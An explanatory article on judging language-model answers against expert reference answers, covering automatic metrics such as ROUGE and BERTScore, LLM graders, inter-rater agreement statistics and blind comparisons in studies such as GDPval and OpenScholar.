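# Human judgement of language model answers against expert reference answers

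## What does it mean to judge a model's answer against an expert's?

Human evaluation against expert reference answers measures how well a language model (a program, such as ChatGPT, that writes text in reply to text) answers open-ended questions. An expert, such as a doctor, answers each question beforehand. The model answers the same question, and people then compare the two answers. Researchers need this method because acceptable free-text answers can vary in wording and often in content, whereas a computer can grade a multiple-choice test by checking the chosen letter. Much of the work comes from medicine, because patients ask questions in their own words and a bad answer can harm them.

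### One question, three scores

*K-QA* (Manes, Ronn and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,212 questions that patients typed to doctors on an online health service, with careful answers written by doctors for 201 of them. One question was about treating high blood pressure in people with diabetes. The doctor recommended a drug from one of two families, ACE inhibitors or ARBs, alone or with certain other medicines. Other doctors on the project then put the essential point in one sentence: "A recommended treatment includes either ACE or ARBs, but not both."

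Suppose a model replies, "A recommended treatment includes ACE or ARBs, or both." The wording is nearly the same as the doctor's, but the advice is the opposite on the one point that matters.

An automatic metric is a fixed formula, or a small trained scorer, that measures how similar a text is to a reference. ROUGE-L, one of the oldest still in use, finds the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Here that series is eight words long, which is 8/9 of the model's answer and 8/11 of the doctor's. The harmonic mean of those fractions is 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes how researchers once counted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3, which this one easily does. BERTScore, a newer metric, also measures similarity, but it compares numerical representations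 of the words in their context, so synonyms earn credit.

A rater is a person who scores or ranks answers. An expert rater, who has professional knowledge of the subject, would see at once that the reply allows the combination the doctor ruled out. A crowdworker, recruited online without such knowledge, could probably see this only with the doctor's sentence alongside the reply.

The remaining option is a model grader, or LLM judge, which is a language model that researchers prompt or train to score another model's answers. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, the grader receives the question, the reference and the answer, and rates their consistency from 0 to 100. The earlier work that introduced this approach counted any answer scoring above 70 as accurate. Such a grader processes the whole sentence, so it can in principle catch the "or both" that ROUGE-L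 scores as a near match.

The choice of method can change which model comes out ahead. Ahmed, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *BanTMedQA*, took medical questions from Bangladeshi Facebook groups, had general practitioners answer them, and scored the same model answers in all three ways. These are their percentages for four of the eight models on one set of questions, put in English:

| Model | BERTScore | Model grader | Human raters |
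|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 46.8 | 78.3 | 67.6 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 46.1 | 71.7 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 46.3 | 80.8 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-V | 43.1 | 54.2 | 47.9 |

BERTScore ranked Claude first, the model grader ranked GPT-5-Mini first, and the human raters ranked Gemini first. BERTScore also gave the models similar scores. Claude and Llama were less than four points apart, compared with about twenty in the human ratings. When the researchers asked the questions in Bangla spelled with Roman letters, however, all three methods ranked Claude first, though BERTScore did so by only a twentieth of a point.

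### Keys, rivals and checklists

A reference answer is one that someone, usually an expert, has written or approved beforehand for comparison with a model's answer. Good ones are expensive. The 201 answers in *K-QA* took doctors roughly 400 hours and cost about $26,000.

Researchers use expert answers in different ways. The grader in *BanTMedQA* scored each candidate answer for agreement with the doctor's, without seeing the question. In other studies, raters see the expert's answer next to the model's, without knowing which is which, and say which they prefer. Only the second method allows a model's answer to be rated above the expert's, because the first gives its top score to answers that match the expert's.

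Judgements also vary in form. An absolute rating places a single answer on a fixed scale. In *HELM Instruct* (2024), Zhang, Mai and colleagues had crowdworkers and two model graders score answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including completeness and conciseness. In a pairwise comparison, raters choose the better of two answers, with or without the option of a tie, so they don't have to decide what a 4 out of 5 means. Zhang and colleagues point out two limitations of this method. A model can win most of its comparisons and still invent facts, because the result is only relative to its opponents. A single overall verdict also doesn't show why a rater preferred an answer. They give the example of two replies to someone who wants to get the smell out of gym shoes. One is a couple of sentences about detergent and deodorizer, and the other is a seven-point list that includes baking soda and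 a night in the freezer. Which reply a rater picks will depend on whether they value detail or brevity, and neither choice is a mistake.

A rubric deals with that by splitting the judgement into a list of criteria, each of which the rater marks as met or not met. In HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, each criterion also carries positive or negative points, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains. Manes and colleagues made similar lists from their reference answers. Doctors, with suggestions from GPT-4, broke each answer into about eight statements and labelled each statement "must have" or "nice to have". Comprehensiveness is the share of the must-have statements that a model's answer contains, and a separate measure is the number of statements of either kind that it contradicts. The invented reply about blood pressure, which scored 0.80 on ROUGE-L, would get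 0 out of 1 for comprehensiveness, with one contradiction.

A rubric can also make grading depend less on the reference answer. *MedRealMM* (2026), a test built on Chinese online consultations, assumes that several replies to the same patient may be clinically appropriate. A model drafts a rubric from the original doctor's reply, and physicians then revise or remove any criterion that fits only that doctor's way of answering, so that the rubric describes acceptable replies in general.

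Few studies rely on one person's verdict. Most use a panel, a group of raters who judge the same answers, but they use those ratings in different ways. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,600 news summaries that three experts each rated from 1 to 5, and treats the median rating as correct. Ahmed and colleagues kept a doctor's answer as a reference only if two other doctors both accepted it. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) describes a panel of five whose votes the researchers kept separate, so a model grader that sided with a three-to-two majority counted as right three times and wrong twice, whereas under majority rule it would have counted as right.

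### How much do two raters agree?

Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how closely, two raters give the same judgement of the same answer. Take two raters who each accept or reject 100 answers:

| | Rater B accepts | Rater B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A accepts | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Rater A rejects | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the raters' verdicts match. Here both raters accept 70 of the 100 answers and both reject 10, so they agree on 80%. But raters who accept most answers will often agree even if they haven't read them. If each rater accepted answers at random 80% of the time, both would accept 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of them and both would reject 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance agreement is 68%.

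Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the raters achieved. With *p*ₒ for observed agreement and *p*ₑ for chance agreement,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.12 / 0.32 = 0.375.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa easier to understand through disagreement. These raters disagreed on 20% of the answers, when chance alone would have led them to disagree on 32%. Their disagreement was 62.5% of the amount expected by chance, so kappa is again 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

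Chance agreement can also be defined in other ways. If the imaginary coins are fair, chance agreement is 50% and the same table yields 0.60. The estimate is also imprecise with a sample of only 100 answers. By the method that Vanbelle and colleagues use, the 95% confidence interval around 0.375 runs from about 0.15 to 0.60. On a widely used scale of verbal labels, 0.375 is "fair", but the cut-offs have no firm basis, and James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics for language research, that they are not universally accepted.

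Cohen's kappa works for two raters who have both judged every answer. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger panels. Krippendorff's alpha goes further: it copes with any number of raters, with gaps where someone skipped an answer, and with graded scales, on which a 4 against a 5 can count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Its formula starts from disagreement,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

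where *D*ₒ is the disagreement observed and *D*ₑ the disagreement expected by chance. James calls alpha equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters sort every answer into plain categories. That is close but not exact. Alpha pools the two raters' habits into one average and includes a small correction for sample size, so the table above gives 0.378 instead of 0.375.

A single agreement figure for a whole panel can hide the source of disagreement. Vanbelle and colleagues use a teaching example in which five obstetricians call 20 fetal heart traces normal or abnormal. Pairs of obstetricians agree on 73% of the traces on average, but one of the five calls far more traces abnormal than the others do, and without that person the average is 88%. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, the five raters compared 120 pairs of answers and reached an alpha of 0.47. Much of their disagreement was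 about whether a difference was big enough to count, since in 63% of the cases where two raters differed, one had called a tie and the other had picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.68.

### Why 80% and 0.375 are not on the same scale

A percentage has its zero at no agreement whatever, and kappa has its zero at chance. The distance between those two points depends on how the verdicts happen to fall. Three pairs of raters who all agree on 80 answers out of 100 can have very different kappas:

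| Each rater accepts | Both accept | Both reject | Split | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 50% | 0.60 |
| 80 | 70 | 10 | 20 | 68% | 0.375 |
| 90 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 82% | −0.11 |

An agreement rate of 80% in one study therefore can't be read as better than a kappa of 0.6 in another. Published studies with nearly equal agreement rates can have very different kappas. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a model grader and a human rater agreed on 90.2% of a sample of answers, with a kappa of 0.814. In *BanTMedQA*, the two doctors who checked each reference answer agreed on 90.4%, with a kappa of −0.011. Solving the kappa formula for chance agreement gives about 47% in the first case and 90.5% in the second, where 95% of all verdicts were "accept". The same thing can happen with graded scales. In *From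 Judgments to Issues* (2026), on extracting legal reasoning from court decisions, scores for the form of summaries matched exactly 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point, yet weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was −0.11.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. Ahmed and colleagues call their kappa uninformative and instead report Gwet's AC1, a coefficient much less sensitive to skewed verdicts, which came to 0.894. But their counts suggest that kappa was still informative. Of 2,000 answers, both doctors accepted 1,804, they split on 192, and both rejected 4. So when one doctor rejected an answer, the other did so 4% of the time, slightly less than the 5% at which doctors rejected answers overall. In the worked example with 100 answers, the corresponding figures are 50% and 20%. The high rate of agreement is therefore good evidence that most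 of the answers were acceptable, but hardly any evidence that two doctors would spot the same bad one.

### Consistent and correct

All these statistics concern reliability, which is how consistent a panel's scores are. They don't show whether the scores are valid, that is, whether they measure the intended quality. If every member of a panel rewards long answers, for example, their scores will agree closely but will measure length. James cites research in which tight deadlines pushed raters towards superficial judgements, which may also raise agreement without making the scores more valid.

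A reference answer affects both how much raters agree and whether their verdicts are correct. It gives every rater the same standard, which should make their verdicts more alike. But if the doctor in the blood pressure example had mistakenly recommended taking both drugs, two careful raters who checked the model's reply against that reference would both have passed it. They would have agreed perfectly, and no coefficient calculated from their verdicts could have revealed the error.

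Low agreement is just as ambiguous. The rater who prefers the short reply about gym shoes and the one who prefers the list may each be consistent, and disagree only because "better" was too loose an instruction. James therefore advises researchers to report evidence of validity alongside any agreement figure, such as examples of ambiguous cases or a comparison with an outside standard.

### Two papers from 2023

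Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared a model's answers to 2,556 multiple-choice survey questions with those of survey respondents in many countries. They used neither raters nor expert answers, but the citation "Durmus et al. 2023" can be confused with another 2023 paper that has Esin Durmus as third author and did compare a model's work with that of professionals. In that paper, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues had raters compare a model's news summaries with summaries by freelance writers, and the raters liked the two about equally. Its first author is Tianyi Zhang, whereas the Zhang of *HELM Instruct* is Yian Zhang. Durmus and colleagues use "subjective" for opinions that vary between people, such as whether men make better business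 executives than women, while Zhang and colleagues use it for judgements of quality that vary between raters of the same text. Alpha was 0.32 when their raters judged which of two summaries contained more facts, and 0.07 when they said which one they preferred overall.

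## Why not leave the scoring to an automatic metric?

Human ratings are slow, expensive and sometimes barely consistent, as the alpha of 0.07 for overall preference shows. A formula gives the same text the same score every time and can score thousands of answers in minutes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) put 737 free-text questions to 15 models, which produced 11,055 answers. A lawyer spending ten minutes on each would need more than 1,800 hours to grade them. The researchers scored all of them automatically and had legal experts check a sample. The usefulness of automatic scoring depends on how well the scores track the quality of the answers.

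### Counting shared words

ROUGE is a family of metrics first developed to evaluate summaries. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L, on which the invented reply about blood pressure scored 0.80, uses the longest series of words shared in the same order (the longest common subsequence).

Take the reference "the drug lowers blood pressure in most adults" and the answer "the drug raises blood pressure in most adults". Their longest common subsequence is everything except the verb, so it is seven words long. If *L* is that length, *m* the number of words in the reference and *n* the number in the answer, then

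recall *R* = *L*/*m*, precision *P* = *L*/*n*, and *F* = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) = 2*L*/(*m* + *n*).

Recall is the share of the reference that turns up in the answer, and precision is the share of the answer that comes from the reference. The *F*-score, their harmonic mean, is the figure that most studies report. Here are three answers scored against the same reference:

| Answer | *L* | *n* | Precision | Recall | *F* |
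|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the drug raises blood pressure in most adults" | 7 | 8 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| "for the majority of patients hypertension eases with this treatment" | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.11 |
| The reference word for word, then 22 words of sound advice | 8 | 30 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

The first answer is wrong and gets the highest score. The second is right, but the only word it shares with the reference is "the". The third is right and more helpful than the reference, but its extra words reduce its score to less than half that of the wrong answer. Any pass mark low enough for the two good answers to pass would also let the wrong one pass.

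Common words like "the" also give unrelated texts scores well above zero. *RECOM* (2026) measured this effect on 11,528 Reddit posts by scoring models' answers against both the real replies and random ones. Mistral's best-match ROUGE-1 score averaged 0.23 with real replies and 0.16 with random ones, so about 70% of the score was unrelated to the question. ROUGE-2 separated real from random replies better, with scores of 0.062 and 0.017, but most answers still scored close to zero.

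### Comparing vectors instead of words

In *BERTScore*, Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) set out to score paraphrases fairly. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars". BLEU, an older metric from machine translation that counts shared runs of words, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than the paraphrase "consumers prefer imported cars".

BERTScore starts by running both texts through a language model such as BERT, which turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the rest of the sentence. It then calculates the cosine similarity between every token in the reference and every token in the answer. This is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each token counts with its best match in the other text. With **x**ᵢ for the *m* reference vectors and **y**ⱼ for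 the *n* answer vectors,

*R* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(**x**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ) and *P* = (1/*n*) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(**x**ᵢ, **y**ⱼ),

and *F* combines them as before. "Imported" now earns credit for being close to "foreign". An optional weighting makes rare words count for more.

Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version. They average the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline *b*, and replace each score *s* with (*s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.8, a raw 0.9 would become 0.5. Rescaling changes the scores but not the order of the models. BERTScores from two studies are comparable only if both used the same language model and the same scaling.

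BERTScore did well on translation. Across 16 systems translating German into English, its average scores correlated 0.999 with average human scores, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. But it did worse than BLEU across five Turkish-to-English systems, with a correlation of 0.499 compared with 0.657. Translation is also a favourable case, because the source text fixes what a good translation has to convey, while an open-ended question leaves much of the content up to whoever answers it.

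BERTScore should give the paraphrase about hypertension a higher score, but it doesn't solve the problem of the wrong verb, because it still averages over words. If the seven shared words each match at close to 1, the wrong answer will score about 0.875 even if "raises" scores 0 against "lowers". In practice the two verbs will probably match quite well, since they occur in similar sentences.

### Long answers

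Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, tested 12 metrics on paragraph-length answers. They hired experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to choose the better of two answers to questions from Reddit. They added crowdworkers' choices from two earlier projects, which brought the total to 3,478 comparisons, and counted how often each metric picked the same answer as the person. Some of the results, in percent:

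| Method of choosing | Experts | Crowdworkers, two model answers | Crowdworkers, human answer against model answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 58 | 53 | 43 |
| BERTScore | 57 | 51 | 46 |
| Always the longer answer | 68 | 57 | 61 |
| GPT-3 trained on crowdworkers' choices | 69 | 59 | 60 |
| Another rater | 80 | 73 | no figure |

Guessing would give 50%. The experts' column has only 109 pairs for ROUGE, so ROUGE's 58% there, with a margin of error of about nine points, may be no better than guessing. Choosing the longer answer did better than both ROUGE and BERTScore in all three columns, and about as well as a model trained on thousands of human choices. Length probably works because longer answers tend to cover more of the question, but anyone who used it to improve a model would get padded answers.

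The references in the experts' set were other people's Reddit answers, and a metric can't do well with a poor reference. *DOLOMITES* (Malaviya, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had better references, which experts in 25 fields had corrected and expanded. The researchers labelled 200 pairs of model outputs themselves, and ROUGE-L and BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, still agreed with those labels less than the other methods they tried. BLEURT ranked GPT-3.5-Turbo first out of 11 models, while GPT-4, used as a grader, rated that model well below the leaders.

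Some metrics in the study by Xu and colleagues did better on a single quality. QAFactEval checks whether the same questions get matching replies from an answer and from a set of source documents. It agreed with raters about which answer was more factual 69% of the time, compared with 46% for ROUGE. In the same kind of comparison, it agreed with their overall preference 50% of the time. BERTScore agreed with raters on coherence 69% of the time in one set of comparisons between two model answers, but only 39% of the time when a person had written one of the answers. So a metric that tracks a quality in one setting may not do so in another. *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025), which collected human judgements of 2,079 answers, likewise found that answer style, answer length and question type biased the metrics. Scoring finer details separately reduced the bias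 for only some metrics.

### Short answers

Metrics should be most reliable when the answer is a name or a date. Exact match, the strictest metric, accepts an answer only if it is identical to one on a list, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles. *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues, 2023) compared exact match with human judgement on 301 factual questions. The 12 models tested gave 1,490 different answers, and two of the paper's authors marked each one right or wrong. They could search the web, but they didn't know which model an answer came from or whether it was on the list.

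The two raters disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), which a third rater settled, and their kappa was 0.73. Chance agreement works out at about 50%, so right and wrong answers were nearly balanced. This kappa is therefore not distorted by an imbalance between them, as it was for the doctors' verdicts in *BanTMedQA*.

In the end the raters accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected. Half of these meant the same as a listed answer. "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995", for example, fails if the list only has "1995". Another fifth were answers to questions with many possible answers, such as an example of a government monopoly, and 15% were more or less precise than the listed answer. In some cases the list itself was wrong. The corrections changed both the scores and the ranking:

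| Model | Exact match (%) | Human raters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6 | 71.4 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9 | 75.8 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 |

InstructGPT was a forerunner of ChatGPT, while DPR and EMDR² were search-based systems built to return short answers. EMDR² ranked first on exact match, and the two versions of InstructGPT ranked last. Human raters put one of those versions first and DPR last. Showing InstructGPT 64 sample questions and answers nearly tripled its exact-match score but raised its score from human raters by only 4.4 points, so most of the apparent gain was in the format of its answers.

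Better matching can fix much of this. On a second set of questions, the listed answers were patterns that allow for several spellings and phrasings. Matching against these patterns ranked the models in the same order as the raters did, except for the two versions of InstructGPT, but still underestimated accuracy by about ten points on average. BEM, a small scorer trained to judge whether two answers are equivalent, also came much closer to the human ranking than exact match did, but it accepted 18 InstructGPT answers that people had rejected. Many of the rejected answers were long statements that included invented details, a mistake that earlier systems had little room to make because their answers were only a few words long.

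### Tests on newer models

The models in those studies are now several generations old, but metrics haven't become better at telling their successors apart. Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026), in *EuroExec*, had business experts rate six models' answers to long questions about management decisions in Europe. For 32 of the questions they also had an expert's answer, so they could calculate ROUGE (in a variant of ROUGE-L for texts of several sentences) and BLEU:

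| Model | BLEU | ROUGE | Expert rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.7 | 0.43 | 4.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.78 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | 0.36 | 3.10 |

The weakest model scored lowest on both metrics. Among the other five, expert ratings differed by almost a full point, while ROUGE scores stayed between 0.41 and 0.43 and were identical for three models.

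For individual answers, ROUGE correlated 0.37 with the average expert rating, while the ratings of two experts correlated only 0.29 with each other across the whole benchmark. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since an average of two ratings is steadier than a single one, but they suggest that ROUGE partly reflects the quality of an answer. Experts have an advantage when scores are averaged over many questions, because one rater's harshness or occasional lapses tend to cancel out, whereas a metric that can't distinguish a good plan from a mediocre one in the same vocabulary makes that mistake on every question.

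The results on Colombian law look even worse for BERTScore. The 15 models' BERTScores ranged from 0.699 to 0.717, while their accuracy on a separate set of multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. Raw BERTScores always bunch together, so the narrow range doesn't by itself show a problem with the metric. The order of the models is stronger evidence, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model on the multiple-choice questions, had the same BERTScore as Qwen 2.5 72B, which got only 67.2% of them right.

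One recent result favours metrics. *BenGER* (2026), which covers legal reasoning in German law, compared ROUGE with the average grade that human reviewers gave 45 solutions without knowing who or what had written them. The correlation was 0.68. With so few solutions, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.8, but even 0.5 would be respectable. ROUGE may suit German legal solutions because they apply named provisions to the facts in a fairly fixed order, and a solution that lacks the expected terms has probably missed the issue. The result may not hold even for other legal questions. When the researchers compared ROUGE with a model grader's scores instead, the correlation ranged from 0.25 to 0.69 depending on the set of answers.

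### Leaving out the reference

One reference can't cover every good answer, so an obvious remedy is to score answers without one. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) surveys metrics that score a text using only the question or source document. Some estimate quality by learning to predict human scores, some by testing whether the source implies what the text asserts, and some by using the probability that another language model assigns to the text.

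Esin Durmus, who also worked on the two 2023 studies, had earlier examined what such metrics respond to, with Ladhak and Hashimoto, in *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022). Two of the metrics, FactCC and DAE, were trained to detect whether a news summary is faithful to its article. The researchers compared them with density, a crude measure of the length of the passages a summary copies from the article. Copying is an easy way to avoid mistakes, so density rises with faithfulness, but it can't distinguish a faithful paraphrase from an unfaithful one. Both metrics' scores correlated more strongly with density than with human ratings of faithfulness: 0.76 against 0.38 for DAE, and 0.59 against 0.36 for FactCC.

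They then took 16 summarization systems and checked how often each metric picked the more faithful of two:

| Metric | All pairs (%) | Pairs of faithful systems that copy little (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0 | 40.5 |
| FactCC | 78.9 | 38.3 |
| DAE | 80.4 | 37.9 |
| Retrained to ignore density | 85.3 | 59.2 |

Over all pairs, the trained metrics looked good, though no better than density. They did worse than guessing when comparing the best systems of the time, which were both faithful and able to use their own words. These percentages are rough because they come from a subset of only 16 systems, but the reason for the failure is clear enough. A metric can rely on a feature that separates good systems from bad ones in one generation, then fail on the next, when all the systems have that feature to the same degree.

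The last row shows a partial fix. The researchers trained a new metric alongside a second component that predicted a summary's density from the metric's internal representation of it. Training rewarded representations that made this prediction fail. The resulting metric relied much less on copying, but it was still wrong about two times in five among the best systems.

Durmus and colleagues found the same thing with conversation. They combined a reply's length with its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model. Neither depends on what the other person said, yet on one of three sets of dialogues the combination matched human ratings better than every trained metric they tested.

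*On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text* (2022) argues more generally that a metric that can score any answer without a reference is in effect a language model, because one could generate answers by searching for the text it scores highest. It will therefore favour output from models like itself, and may give lower scores to better text that a person wrote. However, Ito and colleagues cite work on translation in which a model correctly ranked systems that were better than it was. The concern about bias also applies to model graders, which have largely replaced these metrics.

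### When a metric is enough

A metric can score a new model on the day it comes out, on the same terms as older ones, which human ratings can't easily do. Arnal and colleagues spent more than 4,000 hours of expert time on six models, and they acknowledge that adding newer ones becomes harder as they lose access to the original experts. For short factual answers with well-made patterns, or for translation, a metric may be all a researcher needs. It is also an inexpensive way to detect changes. If ROUGE drops sharply between two versions of the same model, someone should read the answers.

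Accuracy on multiple-choice questions may be a better cheap way to rank models on open-ended questions than an automatic metric such as BERTScore. Manrique and colleagues had two model graders score the correctness of the written answers against the experts' references, and blind scoring by legal experts produced much the same ranking. Multiple-choice accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the model graders' scores, compared with about 0.68 for BERTScore, calculated from the published averages. But multiple-choice accuracy is a poor measure of how good the written answers are. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option 90.5% of the time, while its written answers averaged only 0.447 out of 1 for correctness.

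## How are human ratings against expert answers collected?

There are three main ways to use an expert's answer in human ratings. Raters can use it as a key to mark the model's answer right or wrong, compare the two answers without knowing which is which, or mark the model's answer on each criterion of a rubric based on the expert's knowledge.

The same reply can be judged differently under each method. Suppose a model answers the earlier question about blood pressure and diabetes with "an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, never both, and a blood test after two weeks to check your kidneys and potassium", and the doctor's answer doesn't mention blood tests. If raters mark replies against the doctor's answer, the model's reply is correct, but so is one that leaves out the test. In a blind comparison, a rater may well prefer the model's reply to the doctor's. On a rubric whose only criterion is "either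 ACE or ARBs, but not both", the model's reply scores 1 out of 1, and the advice about the blood test doesn't count towards the score unless someone adds a criterion for it.

### Marking against a key

An expert writes the reference answer, and ideally a second expert checks it. A rater then reads the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and decides whether the model reached the same conclusion as the expert. The score is accuracy, the share of the model's answers that are right.

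Answer keys work best for questions that have one correct conclusion but take some skill to answer, such as a diagnosis. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nori and colleagues tested models in 2025 on diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each of which comes with its solution. Researchers can also get keys from existing tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) mentions that OpenAI made the questions in ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice test, open-ended so that they would be harder and more realistic. The correct option can then serve as the key.

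Most of the work comes before rating starts, because experts have to write the reference answers. But the same answers can be reused for every new model, and looking for a known conclusion should take a rater less time than working out the answer from scratch.

A mark of right or wrong records little about what else is in the answer. An answer might list the right drugs but also include advice to stop checking blood sugar, so raters need to be told in advance whether harmful advice makes an otherwise right answer wrong. Raters who rely on the reference answer will also miss any mistakes in it. The raters in the study by Kamalloo and colleagues could catch such mistakes because they judged answers without the reference.

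### Comparing two answers blind

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) used blind comparison in *GDPval* to measure how close models come to professionals at office work. They work at OpenAI and tested its models among others. *GDPval* covers 44 occupations, including nurses, lawyers and film editors, in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. OpenAI has published 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each occupation.

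For each task, a professional writes a request based on their own work and produces the finished document, spreadsheet or slide deck. This takes almost seven hours on average. The professionals averaged 14 years of experience, and OpenAI turned down about nine in ten applicants. Reviewers check each task at least three times. A model then gets the same request and files. Another professional from the same occupation ranks the unlabelled pieces of work and explains the ranking in writing. The research group Epoch AI summarises the result as a win, tie or loss for the model against the human.

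Seven models each attempted all 220 tasks three times, and three graders judged each attempt, which makes 220 × 3 × 3 = 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Even at one hour each, grading one model would take almost a full working year and cost about $79,000 at the project's minimum rate of $40 an hour.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best. Graders rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. The 2025 version of the paper calls this "just over half" of the tasks, which the 2026 version corrects to "just under half".

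Graders consider style, layout and relevance as well as correctness, so a win rate measures overall preference. The mix of tasks can therefore change which model looks best. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that on plain text Claude won 14% of comparisons and GPT-5 won 22%, but Claude won between 45% and 48% on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. Part of that gap may come from the tasks, since different occupations produce different kinds of file. But presentation also seems to matter, because GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points when Patwardhan and colleagues prompted it to check its files for mistakes and bad formatting.

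Pairwise comparisons can reward correctness as well as polish. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) studied questions with known answers and found that pairwise comparisons ranked models in much the same order as accuracy did. The study doesn't show whether this holds for questions with no single right answer.

A win rate also doesn't show how serious the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts re-rate some of the comparisons that GPT-5 had lost. The experts called the model's work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, in about 3% of these ratings, and bad in about another 26%. In about half, they found it usable but weaker than the professional's work, and in 23% they thought it was better.

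The comparisons may also have been less blind than OpenAI intended. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The graders knew the purpose of the project, so those who recognised a model's work could have marked it up or down for that reason. Researchers can check for this by asking graders, after each verdict, to guess which piece the model produced. If they are right much more than half the time, the comparison isn't really blind.

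*OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) used blind comparison to measure win rates against experts on questions about scientific literature. The OpenScholar system searches 45 million papers and writes an answer with citations. PhD students and postdoctoral researchers wrote the expert answers, taking about an hour on each. Sixteen scientists then compared 108 of these with answers from three systems, and also rated particular qualities of the answers. They preferred OpenScholar's answer to the expert's 70% of the time when the system used GPT-4o, and 51% of the time when it used a much smaller model. When GPT-4o answered without the search, they preferred its answer about 32% of the time.

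With 108 questions, the margin of error is about nine points, so the small model, at 51%, could be somewhat better or somewhat worse than the experts. The other two results, 32% and 70%, are clear. Both systems used GPT-4o, so the gain must come from what OpenScholar added. Asai and colleagues attribute it mainly to coverage and organisation. The experts' answers also reflect only an hour's work, and answers written over a longer time might have been harder to beat.

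### Who grades *GDPval* now?

Newer models have done much better on *GDPval*. These are some of the scores from the original paper, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*:

| Model | Wins or ties against professionals (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9 |

Counting ties as wins raises these scores. If a model and a professional were equally good and graders called a tie 20% of the time, each would win 40% of comparisons, and the model would score 60%. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean the two are equal, although a conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues treats it as parity. GPT-5.5's score means that the professional's work won 15.1% of comparisons, but it doesn't separate the model's wins from its ties.

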